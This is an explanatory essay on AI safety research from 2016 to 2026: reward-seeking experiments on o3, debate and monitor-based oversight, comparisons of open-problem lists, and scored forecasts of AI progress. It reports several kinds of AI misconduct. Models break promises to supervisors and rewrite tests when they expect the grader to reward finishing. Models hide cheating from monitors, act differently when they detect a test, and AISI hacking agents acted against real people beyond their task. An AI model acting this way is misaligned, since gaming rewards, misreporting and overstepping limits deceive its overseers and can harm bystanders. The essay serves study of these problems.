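During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's answers. A model that pursues its developers' goals and one that pursues only a high score behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

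The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing an invented situation. In these documents, the grader at OpenAI rewards finishing a task at any cost, while the leadership insists on honesty. The team trained one copy of a model on them and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never show a model obeying either side, so there is no behaviour to imitate. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise that as a test.

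Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool on a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training, so neither is the model that OpenAI released.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
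|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A test that tempted the model to falsify records showed the same pattern. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to score well.

To check whether later versions might simply have absorbed the documents better, the team used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another in pairs. Over four stages of training, the models sided increasingly with the grader on average across 14 coding tests. In pairs without the grader, the gap between the two sides changed little, though it should have widened too if the models had simply absorbed the documents better.

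Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, a non-profit, supplied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to rewrite the tests for its code. On short programming tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted this version's behaviour by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose less, from 2 points to 15.

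The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also took many attempts to get working, so a failure to find the tendency in a new model could be due to poor documents. The result still bears directly on value learning, because a developer who rewards honesty to correct a dishonest model may teach it only that honesty is being scored.

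### Judging work that is hard to check

Graders and human judges can reward only what they notice. In OpenAI's early work on training from human comparisons, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people who compared the clips.

Language models can also learn to convince human evaluators that wrong answers are right. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer to difficult reading and programming questions. After training on human feedback, the model was not correct more often, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

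One proposed remedy is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and language model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. This setting suits debate because a debater can quote the passage that proves the point. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried tasks in which the judge had all the information but was less capable than the debaters, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Those tasks are closer to checking a research result or a large program, where a judge can miss a mistake even after reading every line.

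Another language model usually judges an agent's behavior by reading a record of its actions. AISI used one to find cheating and checked it against cases that people had already identified. The monitor can still miss some cases, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. When asked about their cheating, the models did not reliably acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

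The 2016 calls also covered how people could step in, which requires them to notice a failure in time. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task allowed. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have a real attacker's tools. It paused its riskiest tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then restricted internet access and began monitoring tests in real time before resuming most of the paused tests around the start of October.

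## What later lists of open problems kept, dropped and renamed

Researchers who oversee AI agents in 2026 work on several problems that the 2016 documents illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot, though they often use other names for them. Groups of experts have published new lists of open problems every few years since 2016, and comparing these lists shows which questions remained, which were reworded and which were dropped.

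### The lists from 2021 to 2026

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues set out to revise "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" after five years. Besides robustness, monitoring and alignment, their list covered systemic safety, which meant using machine learning to reduce dangers around a system, such as cyberattacks on the computers that run it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes monitoring and systemic effects as additions in the 2021 list. They were new compared with the 2016 paper, but monitoring had been on the workshops' agenda from the start.

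In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) listed 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each about the size of a dissertation. They argued that language models raise many problems missing from the 2016 and 2021 lists.

Singapore then convened two international meetings of researchers, companies and governments to agree on priorities. The meetings produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with over 100 contributors from 13 countries.

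The table shows how these lists handle the 2016 and 2017 questions. "Absorbed" means that the list treats the question as part of a larger problem. "No heading" means that the question has no heading of its own, though the text may still mention it.

| Original question | 2021 | 2024 | Singapore, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withstanding altered inputs | Kept: adversarial robustness | Renamed: jailbreaks and prompt injections | Kept, but mostly about jailbreaks |
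| Corrupted training data | Absorbed: hidden model functionality | Renamed: poisoning and backdoors | No heading |
| Data that reacts to the system | Absorbed: feedback loops | No heading; multi-agent safety is closest | No heading; multi-agent safety is closest |
| Recognising strange inputs | Renamed: anomaly detection | No heading | Absorbed: one kind of monitor |
| Knowing when confidence is wrong | Kept: calibration | No heading | No heading; truthfulness is closest |
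| Coping with a large change | Renamed: black swans and tail risks | No heading; uneven performance across domains is closest | Absorbed: robustness testing, later red-teaming |
| Learning what users value | Kept: value learning | Renamed: which values to encode | Absorbed: specification and validation |
| Monitoring and stepping in | Kept: monitoring | Absorbed: risks from agents | Kept: monitoring and intervention |
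| Reward hacking | Renamed: proxy gaming | Absorbed: risks from agents | Kept: reward hacking |
| Side effects | Renamed: unintended consequences | Absorbed: risks from agents | Renamed: unintended consequences |
| Scarce human judgement | Absorbed: proxy gaming | Kept: scalable oversight | Kept: scalable oversight |
| Safe exploration | Absorbed: unintended consequences | No heading | No heading; sandboxing is closest |
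| Guarantees and real people | No heading | No heading; overreliance is closest | Absorbed: system safety assessment |

Only four of the 13 questions still have a recognisable name in 2026, and a familiar name can now refer to a different problem. In 2016, scalable oversight was about a competent inspector with too little time. In the Singapore lists, it is about less capable systems overseeing more capable ones. More time would have solved the first problem, but a less capable overseer may misjudge work however much time it has.

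Names can also change while the stated aim stays the same. Both Singapore editions have a section on whether systems remain trustworthy in novel situations and under attack. The section is called "Robustness testing" in the 2025 edition and "Red-teaming" in the 2026 edition. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, so someone who reads only the headings would not guess that the section also covers accidents.

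The most thorough reframing is *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 list from Oxford by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues. It defines an open problem as an unresolved issue about the processes and techniques organisations should use to manage risk. The list follows the stages of risk management, from planning to mitigation, so its entries cannot be matched one by one with the 2016 questions. It also sorts problems by what is missing: scientific agreement, a fit with established risk management, or proper implementation of methods experts already agree on. The 2016 documents dealt almost entirely with gaps in the science.

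### Why a missing problem may still be unsolved

Calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs have no heading in any of the lists from 2024 onwards, although neither problem had been solved by then. This is partly because the scope changed. The Singapore lists cover general-purpose AI, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which were the best-known application for work on these problems and an example in all three workshop calls.

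Researchers may also abandon a problem because they see no way forward. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the field had discarded some earlier safety problems, but did not say which ones or why. They rated how tractable each of their own problems was. Unintended consequences got the lowest rating, meaning that even a large research effort was unlikely to achieve much at the time. Anomaly detection got the highest, which was for problems with "obvious low-hanging fruit". Two years later, a comparison of about 40 detectors found little improvement on the hardest images, so such ratings are a poor guide to which problems researchers will solve.

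The number of problems listed in an area is a poor measure of how well research there is going. Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area may have few entries because nobody understands it well enough to describe its problems. They also included many of their problems because earlier progress had revealed the underlying difficulties, so a growing list can be a sign of progress.

The lists are not independent of one another. Steinhardt helped write the workshop calls, the 2016 paper and the 2021 list, and he contributed to the 2025 Singapore edition. Stephen Casper, who studies AI safety, worked on the 2024 list, both Singapore editions and the Oxford list. A problem that appears on all of these may partly reflect the lasting interests of a few people. The Singapore editions were also meant to record points of broad agreement, which makes them less likely to include problems that experts dispute.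 The lists are good evidence of what their contributors considered open and worth funding, but finding out what happened to a dropped problem requires looking at the research.

### What the 2016 documents missed

The largest omission was misuse. The workshops considered attacks on a system, but not the use of a working system to attack other people. Amodei and colleagues left misuse out deliberately by limiting their paper to accidents. By 2026, cyberattacks, biological weapons and sexual deepfakes were among the main concerns in Singapore.

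Misuse is harder to prevent when anyone can download a model, because users can switch off its filters and retrain it. The 2025 Singapore Consensus reports that dozens of steps of further training on harmful data often undid the best protections. According to the 2026 edition, the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge withstood several hundred steps. The two figures come from different studies, so they don't show a trend. Leaving dangerous text out of the training data seems to work better. In one experiment in the 2026 edition, this made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning biological hazards as methods applied after training did.

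Language models also undermine the assumption, behind most of the 2016 questions, that training determines what a model can do. They can learn a new task from examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters. Anwar and colleagues describe a proof that a fairly small model can approximate any continuous function, given the right prompt. If this held for commercial models, safety training might never be able to rule out every jailbreak. But the proof relies on specially chosen parameters and unrealistically long prompts, so its practical importance is unclear.

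None of the original questions covered systems that recognise when someone is testing them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives the example of Claude 4.6. Apollo Research concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated this problem in 2021, pointing to simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" under observation and to Volkswagen cars designed to get around emissions monitors.

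The 2026 list also includes a problem that arises from one of the proposed solutions. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, but nobody has verified that the overseers are trustworthy. The list's fourth pillar, societal resilience, starts from the expectation that some failures and misuse will get past every safeguard. Its proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing vulnerable software faster, neither of which involves changing the model.

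### What they saw early

Reward hacking is the clearest example of a problem identified early in the 2016 paper. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes models that exploit loopholes in tests as a leading concern among test designers.

Side effects were slower to return. For years researchers studied them mainly in toy worlds, but Anwar and colleagues expected them from language model agents because instructions in ordinary language leave so much unstated. The cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its objective doesn't mention the vase is an example of the same problem, but language model agents are already on sale.

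The 2017 question about human factors, such as careless or hostile users, also seems more worthwhile in hindsight. It led to no standard benchmark, and the 2021 list had no heading for it, but critics of the 2016 paper came to see the people around a system as the paper's main omission.

### The organisations around the system

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the 2016 paper's five problems with real failures. Their references suggest that they wrote it around 2020. They argued that the 2016 categories describe where a design goes wrong but leave out the companies, users and bystanders who help determine whether anyone gets hurt.

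For safe exploration they chose two fatal crashes, because both companies were using public roads to improve their software. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck near Williston, Florida, after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any time, but he relied too heavily on the system, and its steering-wheel checks did not ensure that he was paying attention. In both cases a safety mechanism existed and worked as designed, but people did not use it.

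Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations using its subscribers' records. Subscribers sued over the exposure of their private data. A designer who breaks a vase by accident wants to avoid it, but Netflix benefited from the data release that put its subscribers' privacy at risk. They concluded that some side effects are conflicts of interest, which a better objective function will not resolve if the company that writes it gains from the harm.

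A cancer adviser that IBM built with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston appeared under the heading of scalable oversight. The center spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. Regulators later approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change the system's recommendations. When the project ended, no doctor had trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

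Not every case fits its heading. The Tesla, for example, was a car on sale to the public, and its driver's inattention has little to do with how a learning system explores. Both crashes fit the workshops' questions about monitoring and human factors much better, so the criticism applies more to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" than to the 2016 and 2017 agenda as a whole. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) made the same criticism of the International AI Safety Report, which the Singapore lists build on.

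Defenders of the narrow framing usually argue that it made experiments possible. Hendrycks and colleagues did not answer Raji and Dobbe directly, but they wrote that "research on simplified problems helps drive progress", while warning against too much attention to any one simplification. The record supports them, since a fixed limit on pixel changes let researchers compare defences across a decade, and grid worlds let them count side effects. Nobody has a comparable test for a company's safety culture, so a list that began with it in 2016 would probably have produced fewer results that others could check.

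But companies also have to use the results. The 2026 Singapore Consensus concedes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and it calls for stronger incentives and accountability as well as better methods. Raji and Dobbe had argued something close to this. The technical work is still just as necessary, as Raji and Dobbe's first case illustrates. Uber's software failed to identify a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and either better software or an attentive operator might have saved her.

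## Forecasts of progress that were registered and scored

These lists of open problems did not include expected dates for solutions, so nobody can tell whether progress has been slower than expected. From 2021 onwards, other groups recorded forecasts with dates, probabilities and sometimes prize money. Few of their questions concern reliability, but the others help show how well people predict AI progress in general.

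### How forecasters earn a score

Someone who forecasts a benchmark score spreads probability over the possible results. Forecasts are commonly summarized by a 90% interval, the range the forecaster believes has a 90% chance of containing the result. If the interval for next June runs from 60% to 80%, a result of 70% falls inside it and a result of 85% falls outside. Either result alone proves little, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's intervals should miss one result in ten. Such a forecaster would miss two or more of four independent questions about 5% of the time.

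Counting how often results fall inside forecasters' intervals would reward vagueness, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the result. Many scorers therefore use a logarithmic score. They divide the probability the forecaster gave to values near the result by the probability those values would have under an even spread over the whole scale, then take the logarithm. Suppose a forecaster spreads 90% of the probability evenly over the 20 points between 60% and 80%, and 10% evenly over the other 80 points. The ratio is 4.5 inside the interval and 0.125 outside it, so a result inside scores ln 4.5, or about 1.5, and a result outside scores ln 0.125, or about −2.1.

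If the outcome falls within the interval nine times in ten, the average score is 1.15. If it does so only half the time, the average is −0.29, which is worse than the even spread. A forecaster who is also right half the time but puts only 50% on the interval averages 0.22.

For questions with a few possible answers, scorers often use the Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, a research tournament on world affairs, used a version that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. Giving every answer equal odds would have scored 0.53 on one set of questions, while the best forecaster of the second year scored 0.14, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. About 70% of the top group, the superforecasters, kept that status from one year to the next, so luck alone cannot explain their results. But small differences in skill take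 many questions to detect. A scorer needs roughly 100 predictions made at 70% to distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, had the forecasting company Hypermind run a contest on AI progress. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. The table gives the results for the first deadline.

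| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 (robust accuracy) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. The result was near the edge of what forecasters had expected, but they had given it a reasonable probability. The MATH result was far above their range. They had expected 52% in 2025, and a model almost reached that score three years early.

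Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3% on MATH, on the day of the deadline. Steinhardt later put the previous record at 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, forecasters would have overestimated progress on MATH too.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average prize came to about $20 per question. Hypermind's software also limited how widely they could spread their probabilities on some questions. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU interval would have contained the result without this limit. A better-paid group, Samotsvety, had not expected such a high MATH score either. Steinhardt paid it about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, and it gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% even then.

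In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The record score on MATH had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021. Progress on a new benchmark usually slows after an early jump, so he assumed 60% of that speed, which gave about 71% after a year. His research group also listed improvements that nobody had yet made, such as a better way to choose among a model's many attempted solutions, which led to a similar figure. He gave a 12% chance of no significant progress, and his median forecast was 73%. The MATH result, 69.6%, and the MMLU result were both well within his ranges. Hypermind's forecasters also did well on MATH that year but again badly underestimated MMLU.

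Steinhardt's 2023 review covered only MATH and MMLU. Nobody appears to have published scores for the contest's later robustness forecasts, although the results are available. Forecasters expected the RobustBench record to reach 70.4% by June 2022, but it did not pass that level until 2023, at least six months late.

Forecasters expected progress to slow. The record rose by about 7.3 points a year between the end of 2017 and the end of 2020. Their forecast for June 2022 implied a rise of about 3 points a year after 2020, but the actual rise was less than half a point a year. Forecasters in 2021 may have seen slightly different scores, because RobustBench has re-tested early models with newer attacks.

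### How much one robustness question can show

Steinhardt thought the results suggested that AI capabilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly, which he found somewhat worrying. His conclusion about safety is based on one question, since robustness was the only one of the four benchmarks that fell short. Even if safety had nothing to do with which benchmark fell short, there was a one in four chance that it would be robustness.

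*Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), the post that introduced the contest on Steinhardt's blog, Bounded Regret, described all four benchmark questions as about "future capabilities" and did not single out robustness as a safety question. Calling it one is reasonable, but doing so after seeing the results makes the pattern less convincing than if it had been predicted.

Forecast errors depend partly on what people expected, so it helps to compare the rates of progress directly. Between March 2021 and June 2022, the MATH record closed 47% of the gap between its starting point and 100%. From the end of 2020 to June 2022, the robustness record closed 2% of its gap to 100%, or 3% of the gap to a ceiling of 90%. So Steinhardt was right about adversarial robustness in that period, regardless of what forecasters had expected.

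The contest results support conclusions about safety in general much more weakly than conclusions about robustness. Ren and colleagues' comparison of safety tests showed that accuracy on naturally difficult photographs rises almost in step with capability, while resistance to attack does not. If Steinhardt had chosen such photographs for the contest, he might have concluded that safety was keeping up with capability.

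### Other forecasts about reliability

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023), researchers at FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

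The definition of a solution set a low bar, requiring only that attackers cannot in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. An attacker could still trick a system into giving away 10% more in every trade, or temporarily divert most of its resources. A model could fail the CIFAR-10 test on a quarter of the images and still meet this definition.

Nobody can score these probabilities yet, and some may never be scorable, because the forecast has no dates and no amount of waiting could confirm that a solution will never come. Under the simple version of the Brier score, the 20% forecast will earn 0.04 if transformative AI arrives first and 0.64 if the solution does. One such event would reveal little about whether 20% was a sensible figure. The researchers also wrote that a solution within the next decade seemed unlikely to anyone who expected transformative AI soon, given how little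 the previous decade had achieved. The slow rise on CIFAR-10 since then is consistent with that view, but also with a solution in the 2040s or none at all.

In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on the website Metaculus that produced more easily scored forecasts. Participants predicted, among other things, how many preprints researchers would post in various subfields, including one that combined AI safety, interpretability and explainability. The table covers the two years to February 2023.

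| Subfield | Median forecast | Actual number | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, interpretability or explainability | 1,433 | 1,211 | 18% |
| Few-shot learning | 4,477 | 4,089 | 9% |
| Computer vision | 44,676 | 37,123 | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8,769 | 7,202 | 22% |
| Language processing | 21,083 | 17,199 | 23% |

Forecasters overestimated the number of papers in all five subfields, and their error for safety was about average, so the figures are not evidence that safety research grew unusually slowly compared with expectations. Paper counts measure activity, though, and researchers can publish thousands of papers without solving a subfield's main problem.

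### The wider record of AI forecasts

By June 2023, 69 of the Metaculus tournament's 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and paper counts. These errors cancelled out when he pooled all the questions, and he found no overall bias. The forecasts did only a little better than spreading probability evenly across the possible answers, with an average logarithmic score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus.

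Prieto doubted that some of these questions had much to do with AI progress. The computing questions, for instance, covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. He also found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Four of these questions concerned AI achievements: scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in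 July 2025, which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

The same people expected too much of climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about everything new. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and continuing the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. On the robustness question in Steinhardt's contest, a forecast of no change from the end of 2020 would have missed by 0.7 points, while the contest's forecast missed by 3.8.

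Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, reviewed a survey of 421 people's predictions for 2025. Most respondents worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table combines results from this survey with the climate forecasts from the 2022 tournament.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
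| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% |
| Cost of a kilogram of green hydrogen, 2024 (superforecasters) | $4.50 | $7.50 |
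| Carbon dioxide captured from air, 2024 (superforecasters) | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Forecasts in the 2025 survey were much closer to the actual benchmark results than those in the 2021 contest. The survey's participants were forecasting only a short time ahead, had recent trends to extrapolate, and were unusually inclined to expect rapid progress. None of the benchmarks in the survey or the 2022 tournament measured calibration, resistance to attack or detection of unfamiliar inputs.

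Some forecasters expected too much. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures of progress had moved at roughly 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the project's scenario of very rapid AI development. Later in 2026 the project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions about 2025 that it sampled had overestimated AI. The sample is biased, because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from it.

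All these forecasts looked ahead only a few years, so they offer no base rate for predictions about a decade of research. Yearly predictions give a rough idea of success rates over short periods. By the published count of the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, 31 of its 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024 came true, 8 came partly true and 20 failed. The report's team chose these predictions, and many concerned unlikely events, so a hit rate of 53% is better than it sounds. Longer forecasts are harder to improve because forecasters get few chances to check their predictions and learn from the errors (Sempere, 2023, *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*).

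### Four explanations for uneven progress

Forecasters underestimated progress in some areas and overestimated it in others, but their forecasts do not explain why MATH scores rose so much faster than robust accuracy. Four explanations fit some of the evidence, and each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | Where progress should be fast | Where it should be slow |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Anything that larger models do better without special effort | Properties that do not follow from general capability |
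| An adversary | Inputs that arise by chance or from nature | Inputs that somebody chooses in order to cause a failure |
| Unclear targets | Problems with a fixed test that anyone can run | Problems whose solution nobody can define |
| Effort | Problems that attract many researchers and much money | Problems that few people work on |

Scale is a good explanation for progress on the benchmarks that surprised forecasters. GPT-4 set the 2023 MMLU record without special training for that test. Larger and more varied training sets also produced most of the gains on photographs with natural distribution shifts. Scale also helps against adversarial attacks, but far less. Estimates by Bartoldson and colleagues imply that each tenfold increase in training computation would raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of slightly under two percentage points on the way to human performance.

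An experiment with the game of Go shows that a program can be highly capable without being robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays better than any human. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo, and it won 97% of its games. KataGo searches through possible positions before each move, and it is already far above human level when it searches 2,048. An improved attacker still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million.

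This result is evidence against the hope that robustness will arrive once systems are good enough. An unclear objective is also an unlikely explanation, since Go has exact rules and a definite winner. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, which is a form of training against an opponent, but it had never played an opponent that searched for its particular weaknesses.

Adversaries don't explain all of the difficulty. Detectors of unfamiliar images improved little on the hardest cases between 2016 and 2023, although nobody was trying to fool them. Calibration under shift also proved difficult without an attacker. Nor do adversaries always win in the end. Codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades, and DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. But its successor, AES, a standard since 2001, was still considered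 secure in practice when FAR.AI's researchers made the comparison.

Unclear targets plausibly held back work on side effects and monitoring, neither of which has a test like the one on CIFAR-10. They also help explain why jailbreak research is so hard to assess. But a clear target is not enough, since the best model on CIFAR-10 still fails on more than a quarter of the images.

Effort is a similarly weak explanation for results in adversarial robustness. Researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on the subject by 2020, and FAR.AI's researchers concluded that the problem was far from neglected but had seen only modest progress. Effort seems more important for language model safeguards, since Davies credited engineering for the differences between models. Engineering is a different kind of effort from writing papers, and a company with paying customers has reason to fix weaknesses that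 an academic might only describe.

The explanations would be easier to separate if a leading company spent 100 times as much as anyone has on the CIFAR-10 test. If money and staff were the main obstacle, the score should jump and stay high. If the adversary is the main obstacle, new attacks should erase much of the gain. If only scale matters, the score should rise by a few points, as the formula implies. Nobody has a commercial reason to run this experiment on 32-by-32-pixel images, so evidence will more likely come from product safeguards, where several of the conditions change at once.

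### When AI does the research

All the base rates from 2016 to 2026 describe research that people mostly did themselves. AI systems have begun to do parts of this research, including designing attacks, as the coding agent in *Claudini* did. If research becomes much faster, a rate measured in points per year may be a poor guide to future progress.

FAR.AI's researchers had this possibility in mind when they judged a solution more than twice as likely to come after transformative AI as before it. They expected that AI would make research cheaper, and that an economy dependent on vulnerable systems would spend far more on protecting them, perhaps as much as the world spends on information security. But attackers would have the same tools and more to gain. Whether defenders benefit overall depends on whether some defences are hard to find but almost impossible to break once found, as seems to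 be the case in cryptography.

Automation could help attackers first, because an automated researcher can verify an attack much faster than a defence. Attacks that are easy to produce would also help honest defenders, who could discard weak ideas before publishing. Automation might therefore lower reported robust accuracy at first while researchers learn more about which defences work, and a forecaster who looked only at the scores would mistake this progress for decline.

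How soon the CIFAR-10 record reaches 90% depends on the kind of obstacle that remains. The record rose by about two points a year between the end of 2020 and 2024. At that pace it would take about eight more years to reach 90%, and research twice as fast would cut this to four. But if further gains depend mainly on training computation, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, faster research helps only when it produces better algorithms. A single new idea could then matter more than any change of pace, and past averages are little help in predicting when one will come.

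Forecasters also need a stable measure to notice that research has sped up. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public data on 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's test had also changed. For seven systems measured on both versions, a doubling on the old scale corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If horizons doubled every seven months on the old version, they would double about every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the systems. With so few systems, the estimate is uncertain, and the true difference could be close to zero.

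By this standard, the RobustBench record is unusually good, but it might not show an acceleration in robustness research if people no longer submit their models.

AI may also do more of the forecasting. Steinhardt ended his 2022 review by wondering whether models could improve at forecasting as quickly as they had at mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that models have probably caught up with the best human forecasters on that benchmark. Models could forecast hundreds of reliability measures at little expense, where Steinhardt's contest had one. Scorers could then learn within a year or two whether robustness usually falls short of expectations, though they could not check forecasts for the 2030s until then.
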